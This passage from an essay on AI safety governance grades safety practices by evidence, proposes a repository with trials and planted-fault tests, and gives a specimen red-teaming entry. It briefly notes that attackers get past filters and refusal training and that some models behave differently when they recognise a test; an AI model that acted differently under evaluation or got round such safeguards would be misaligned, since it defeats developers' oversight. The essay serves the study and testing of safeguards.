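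Their advice may well be sensible, but it is closer to the expert judgement behind the CIS Controls than to the experiments on filters. The practice is new enough for developers to test it before everyone adopts it. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with a detailed spec and one with a short list of rules, and compare their behaviour in situations that neither document mentions. This would show whether detail improves behaviour in tests. The effect of publishing a spec would be harder to measure, because it depends on outsiders reading the spec, noticing when a model departs from it and persuading the developer to respond.

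### How the AI practices compare

The grades below separate a practice's immediate job, such as finding faults or blocking dangerous answers, from its effect on harm. "Strong" means controlled tests or repeated experience clearly support a practice, and "weak" means the evidence is indirect or seriously flawed. An "untested" practice may still be useful. Any of these grades could soon be out of date because of a lack of stable scientific consensus, which Ziosi and colleagues attribute to the speed of technological change.

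| Practice | How widely it has spread | Evidence that it does its immediate job | Evidence that it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | At least 12 companies by late 2025; several laws now require them | Weak: a few cases where one seems to have changed a release | Untested |
| Capability evaluations | Most leading developers run some | Moderate: they show what a model can do, but can miss abilities | Untested |
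| Red-teaming | Almost universal among leading developers | Strong for finding faults; untested for showing how many remain | Untested |
| Safety benchmarks | Widely used | Weak: many scores mostly follow general capability | Untested |
| System cards | Common among leading developers, uneven elsewhere | Moderate: they inform specialists, but have gaps | Untested |
| Outside review | A few developers; Illinois requires audits from 2028 | Moderate: it has corrected public claims, mostly at one company | Untested |
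| Refusal training | Almost all leading models | Moderate: attacks succeed less often, but persistent attackers get through | Weak: indirect evidence from images on X |
| Filters | Several leading developers, with the strongest often covering biology | Strong in tests, though experts can still get past them | Weak: indirect evidence from images on X |
| Removing dangerous training data | Some developers | Strong in small models; little evidence from leading ones | Untested |
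| Watermarks and labels | Common but inconsistent; some laws require them | Moderate for content that nobody has altered; weak against deliberate removal | Untested |
| Model specifications | A growing number of developers worldwide | Untested | Untested |
| LIME and SHAP explanations | Included in some official AI toolkits | Weak: a biased system can make them look harmless | Untested |
| Four-fifths rule outside hiring | Included in some official AI toolkits | Weak: it can approve a system that fails one group far more often | Untested |

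## Ways to share AI safety practices without copying untested ones

Researchers can rarely test whether an AI safety practice prevents serious incidents, because such incidents are too uncommon. Suppose 2% of model releases lead to one, and a practice halves that to 1%. A researcher compares releases with and without the practice, and wants an 80% chance of finding a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. A standard formula gives the number of releases needed in each group:

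(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. The middle part of the formula accounts for random variation, and the last part is the square of the difference the researcher hopes to detect. With 2,300 releases in each group, the researcher would expect only about 46 incidents without the practice and 23 with it. If a dozen developers each released ten models a year, and half the releases used the practice, the study would take about 38 years.

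Evaluators must therefore judge most AI practices on intermediate measures, which count events between the practice and the harm, such as attacks that get past a filter. If a safeguard cut the share of successful attacks from 20% to 10%, the same formula would give a sample size of only about 200 attacks per group. Intermediate measures can mislead, as when chlorhexidine seemed to reduce pneumonia but nobody had shown that it saved lives. They are still more informative than process measures, such as the number of red-teaming exercises a developer has held.

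### What to record about each practice

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures from 13 documents into a public database, including ten from the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Each entry has an identifier, a name and usually a description. The database is useful for finding out what people have proposed, but the researchers did not evaluate whether the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another. They also warn against taking frequent mention as a sign of quality. For example, 127 of the measures concern testing and auditing and only nine concern training models to follow human values and intentions, but this does not show that testing and auditing work better.

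*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is probably the most detailed published proposal for stricter rules. It is a code for research claims, such as a claim that a training method makes models more honest, so a repository of practices would have to adapt it. Some other useful rules are inferences from failures in medicine and security.

| Design choice | Where it comes from |
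|---|---|
| Separate lists of common and recommended practices | Existing documents by METR and Anthropic; inferred from hospital ratings |
| A stated mechanism, outcome, comparison and record of failures | Saeri and colleagues propose linking measures to risks; the rest is mostly inferred from medicine and security |
| More evidence for higher stakes | Navaie, and the debate over hospital practices |
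| Publication of null results | Navaie |
| Review dates | Navaie, for decisions to withhold information; inferred from medicine for the practices themselves |
| Raters who are independent of adopters | Navaie, for checks on research; inferred from medicine for ratings of practices |

Compilers can publish a list of what developers do early because it only has to be accurate, whereas recommending a practice requires judging whether it works. METR tells readers that it does not endorse the company policies it collects, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts the company's recommendations for the whole industry in a separate chapter. If compilers combine the two lists, people can mistake a practice's popularity for evidence that it works. For example, the American panel that encouraged rapid response teams gave their wide adoption as one of its reasons.

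Each entry on the recommended list should explain how the practice is supposed to prevent harm and which outcome should change. *Unsafe at any AUC* criticises "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" in AI, including some auditing and documentation, that people carry out without considering how they lead to safety. Of the 831 measures in the database, 292 come from documents that do not explicitly link their measures to particular risks. Saeri and colleagues also found that documents use "red teaming" to describe different activities done by different people, so two developers could adopt the same entry and do different things.

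The entry also needs to compare the practice with alternatives, because red-teaming may look excellent beside no testing but add little to a good set of automated tests. A record of known failures would help developers who cannot discover them alone. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Seventeen worried that the available controls worked inconsistently, and developers lacked methods for checking whether a control reduced risk once a product was in use.

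Raters should grade a practice separately for each effect and have a separate label for "untested", which was missing from the summary table of the American hospital panel's first round of voting. Navaie would also require more evidence when more depends on a claim. Researchers with an exploratory idea would only have to label it as conjecture, record their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a developer used to justify releasing a model would need independent verification and a red-team report, among other things. A repository could likewise accept a free reminder to staff based on a good argument, but require strong tests of any safeguard that developers will cite as a reason to release a more dangerous model.

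Expert opinion could provide the first grades. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about how severe various risks are and who should deal with them, but not about which measures work. It suggests studying that question separately with the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. This would be quick, but the experts may share mistaken assumptions, so a grade based on opinion alone should stay low.

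Companies have little reason to publish null results, which show no clear effect. Navaie asks researchers to register their plans in advance and report everything they find. Registration lets compilers see which tests began but never produced a published result. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. With so few papers, all coded by one person, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, but independent checks are evidently not routine.

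A review date keeps a repository from endorsing a practice long after anyone last checked it. For AI, an event may be a better trigger for review than a date. For example, compilers could review every entry on behavioural tests when models begin to recognise such tests much more often. If a review does not happen on time, the entry should lose its rating automatically. The US national registry of mental health programmes had no such rule, so its entries stayed online after work on them had stopped.

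People who will have to adopt a practice, or who sell it, should not grade it. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI will face this problem if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch it without government oversight, as The Information reports they plan to. Raters can't easily be fully independent in a field where the same few experts advise everyone, but they can disclose their funding, former employers and any special access to models. Navaie suggests that funders put 5–10% of their safety research budgets into grants for teams that try to refute prominent claims.

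### Tests that developers could run

A developer with millions of users can randomly assign a new safeguard to half of them. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous answer and the safeguard halves that rate, the formula gives a sample size of about 47,000 conversations per group, which a popular service would reach very quickly. The developer should assign whole accounts rather than single messages, because a person who is refused may ask again. Conversations from one account tend to be alike, so the trial would need more than 47,000 per group. The other half of users can keep the current safeguard, so the trial need not leave anyone unprotected.

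A safety framework or review board affects all of a company's users at once, so the company cannot test it by randomly splitting traffic. Instead, different teams or companies can adopt the practice at different times, in random order. The CHORAL trial used this design in reverse when six intensive care units stopped using chlorhexidine one by one.

The small number of AI developers limits what staggered adoption can show. If an evaluator randomly picks three of six companies to start first, there are 20 possible choices, so even a useless practice has a one in 20 chance that all three adopters do better than all three of the others. A trial that starts with six of 12 product teams is much more informative, because the equivalent chance is one in 924. But teams in one company share managers and tools, and those told to wait may pick up the practice early. Navaie proposes a similar trial of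 the research code itself. A funder, laboratory or publication venue would apply the code to one group of projects and compare them with a group under the existing rules.

Many AI safety practices are reviews meant to catch problems. An evaluator can test them by planting faults, much as security teams send fake phishing emails. Researchers can train a "model organism", a model with a known dangerous tendency. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers test their precautions on such models. If evaluators hide 20 faults in several models and a review finds 15, the review's true detection rate is probably between 51% and 91%. The evaluators should also include some models without planted faults, to see how often reviewers raise false alarms.

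Planted faults are less informative when they are unrealistic. A tendency that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Reviewers may also look harder than usual when they know they are being tested, so planting a few faults throughout the year is better than holding one announced exercise.

A developer can also try removing a practice, which is the most direct way to find out whether it is a ritual. Suppose a company requires staff to fill in a long form before each release, and reviewers who use it catch 80% of planted faults. The company is willing to drop the form if the catch rate falls by less than 10 percentage points. If the form makes no difference, the company needs to test about 200 planted faults with the form and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of showing that the fall is within this limit. This assumes the company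 accepts a 5% risk of dropping the form when removing it lowers the catch rate by the full 10 points. This is a lot of work for one form, but staff might otherwise fill it in for years. Trial removal suits paperwork and duplicate checks, but it would be reckless to try it on the only safeguard against a catastrophic use.

### A specimen entry for red-teaming

An entry for red-teaming before release could look like this:

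| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Practice | People who did not build the model try to make it misbehave for a set time. The developer repairs serious faults, and the team attacks again. |
| Current use | Almost universal among leading developers |
| Recommendation | Provisional: adopt it and take part in the test below |
| Mechanism | The team finds faults before users do, and the developer repairs them or delays the release |
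| Intended outcome | Fewer serious faults in the released product, and so less harm |
| Comparison | The same amount of staff time spent on automated tests |
| Strength of evidence | Strong for finding faults; untested for showing how many remain and for reducing harm |
| Known failures | Results depend on the testers' skill; teams regularly miss faults; some models behave differently when they recognise a test |
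| Minimum report | The threat, the limits on the attackers, what counts as success, and a public summary |
| Withheld details | Working attacks, which only vetted researchers may see |
| Attached test | Planted faults throughout the year, and extra red-teaming for a random half of new products |
| Raters | People with no financial stake in any adopter or testing company |
| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner if the planted faults show a detection rate below 50% |

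Ziosi and colleagues describe the first two failures and cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on released models from seven companies. The minimum report's contents follow Navaie, who would treat a red-team report without them as a warning sign. The 50% limit is only an example. Adopters should agree on a figure before the test begins, or they may later convince themselves that whatever the team achieved was good enough.

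The attached test is more practical than a trial that counts catastrophes. Suppose outsiders report an average of ten serious faults in a product's first three months, and extra red-teaming cuts this to seven. If faults appear independently, about 15 products in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real products vary much more than this, and popular ones attract more reports, so a trial would need more products or careful matching. A large company could still run one within a few years.

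This entry would give a release manager good reason to keep the red team, but little reason to treat a clean report as proof of safety. It also shows that the recommendation would change if the extra red-teaming made no difference, since the developer could use those weeks for automated tests or repairs instead.

### Secrecy, competition law and gaming

Developers may object that a detailed repository would expose trade secrets. Navaie responds by comparing them to drug companies, which publish trial protocols, statistical plans and data on harmful effects, but not how they make a drug. An AI developer could similarly report how often a filter stopped attacks without revealing how it built the filter.

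Competition law is a more difficult obstacle because it restricts what rival companies may agree to do. Gold (2026) reported an attempt to change the law for AI in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the big AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question of an exemption to a panel of contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One option it gave them was that existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

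The Chamber asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. A repository requires much less coordination, because each developer can publish its test results and still decide alone what to adopt and when to release a model. This should be easier to defend in court, though nobody can be sure while the law is in dispute. A staggered trial across companies would involve closer coordination, so an independent body should choose the order in which companies start and collect the data, and the companies should take legal advice before they join.

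Some information is dangerous whoever owns it, such as instructions that reliably get past a filter on biological weapons. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with dangerous details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee that includes people from outside the study would choose the level. Its members would have to describe who could misuse the material and how much harm this might cause, consider ways to reduce the danger, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. They would sign a public record of the kind of material they withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would have to be new members.

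This is more demanding than the redaction process in METR's review of Anthropic, where the company decided what to remove. It would also be slower and need many qualified reviewers, so a repository should probably reserve it for the few entries with hazardous details.

Companies will be tempted to game any grade that customers or regulators value. Navaie recommends checking claims at random, so that a company cannot steer auditors towards its best work. If auditors check a random tenth of claims each year, a company with one unsupported claim has a 10% chance of having it checked that year, while a company with eight has a 57% chance that auditors will check at least one. Navaie also wants developers to publish digital fingerprints of their files, which would reveal any later change, and to keep a public list of reported errors. Navaie acknowledges that well-funded companies may still produce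 convincing documents with nothing behind them. Results from tests with planted faults are harder to fake, because they depend on whether reviewers find the faults.

The rules could also become a ritual. Two people who independently scored three papers on Navaie's criteria agreed on 83% of the scores, which suggests that others could apply the criteria. But nobody has shown that research with high scores is more reliable, and Navaie says the code should count as a proposal until trials have tested it. People running a new repository should likewise check whether the practices they grade highly do better in later tests than the ones they grade poorly.

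*Unsafe at any AUC* raises a deeper objection. It argues that safety depends on how people, technology and incentives interact, not on separate practices, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. A practice that fails alone may succeed in combination with others, as diversity training seemed to. Evaluators can test some combinations, for example by randomly assigning product teams to four groups: one with extra red-teaming, one with a safety officer who can delay a release, one with both and one with neither. This would show whether red-teaming helps only when somebody has the power to act on its findings. It would not capture the culture of a whole company, which evaluators will have to judge by other means.

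### Early sharing and provisional adoption

These rules take time to follow, and AI capabilities are advancing quickly, so developers have good reason to publish their practices early, before anyone has tested them. A detailed public description can help every developer, including small ones that belong to no industry body, so a precaution can protect more than one company's users. Outsiders can also point out flaws before the practice becomes routine. Anthropic says risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and other companies need a published description to adopt or improve a practice.

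Early sharing can also influence the law. The essay *responsible scaling policy v3*, which explains the reasoning behind Anthropic's policy, describes a hope that governments willing to act would treat companies' voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation. If governments were unwilling, those practices might be the best protection available.

But a minimum standard made of untested practices can be hard to change, as the payment card industry's 90-day password rule shows. Early sharing could also spread useless practices. Openness also suits some practices better than others. Developers lose little by publishing their procedures for incident reports or red-teaming, but details of their security could help thieves, and some alignment techniques could help rivals build more capable models. Developers may have to share these within a smaller group.

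As a middle course, repositories can publish untested practices early, and developers can adopt them provisionally while testing whether they work. Suppose a new practice has a 50% chance of preventing four incidents a year across the industry, and otherwise does nothing. To make room for it, developers must drop an older practice. A reliable test takes two years, after which developers keep whichever practice turns out better. The table shows how many incidents each approach is expected to prevent over ten years, compared with keeping the older practice throughout.

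| Approach | Older practice prevents one incident a year | Older practice prevents three a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a small separate test, then decide | 12 | 4 |
| Everyone adopts now and nobody tests | 10 | −10 |
| Half adopt now, the other half serve as the comparison, then all decide | 13 | 3 |

Provisional adoption does best when the older practice is weak, because half of the industry benefits during the test, but waiting is slightly better when the older practice is strong. Adoption without a test is the worst choice in both cases, and with a strong older practice it is far worse than doing nothing. The numbers are invented, and a real test could give the wrong answer. The case for waiting would also be stronger if the new practice might itself cause harm. Even so, the example suggests that developers who want to move quickly don't need to skip the test, since they can adopt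 a practice and test it at the same time.

Provisional adoption needs firm terms, or it will become permanent. Before anyone adopts the practice, the compilers should name who will run the test, what result would end the recommendation and when that result is due. Adopters should agree to publish their results whatever they are. If developers cannot all start at once, they could draw lots for their starting dates, which would create a comparison group with almost no extra effort. If nobody has run the test by the due date, the compilers should move the practice back to the list of things developers do, where it carries no recommendation.
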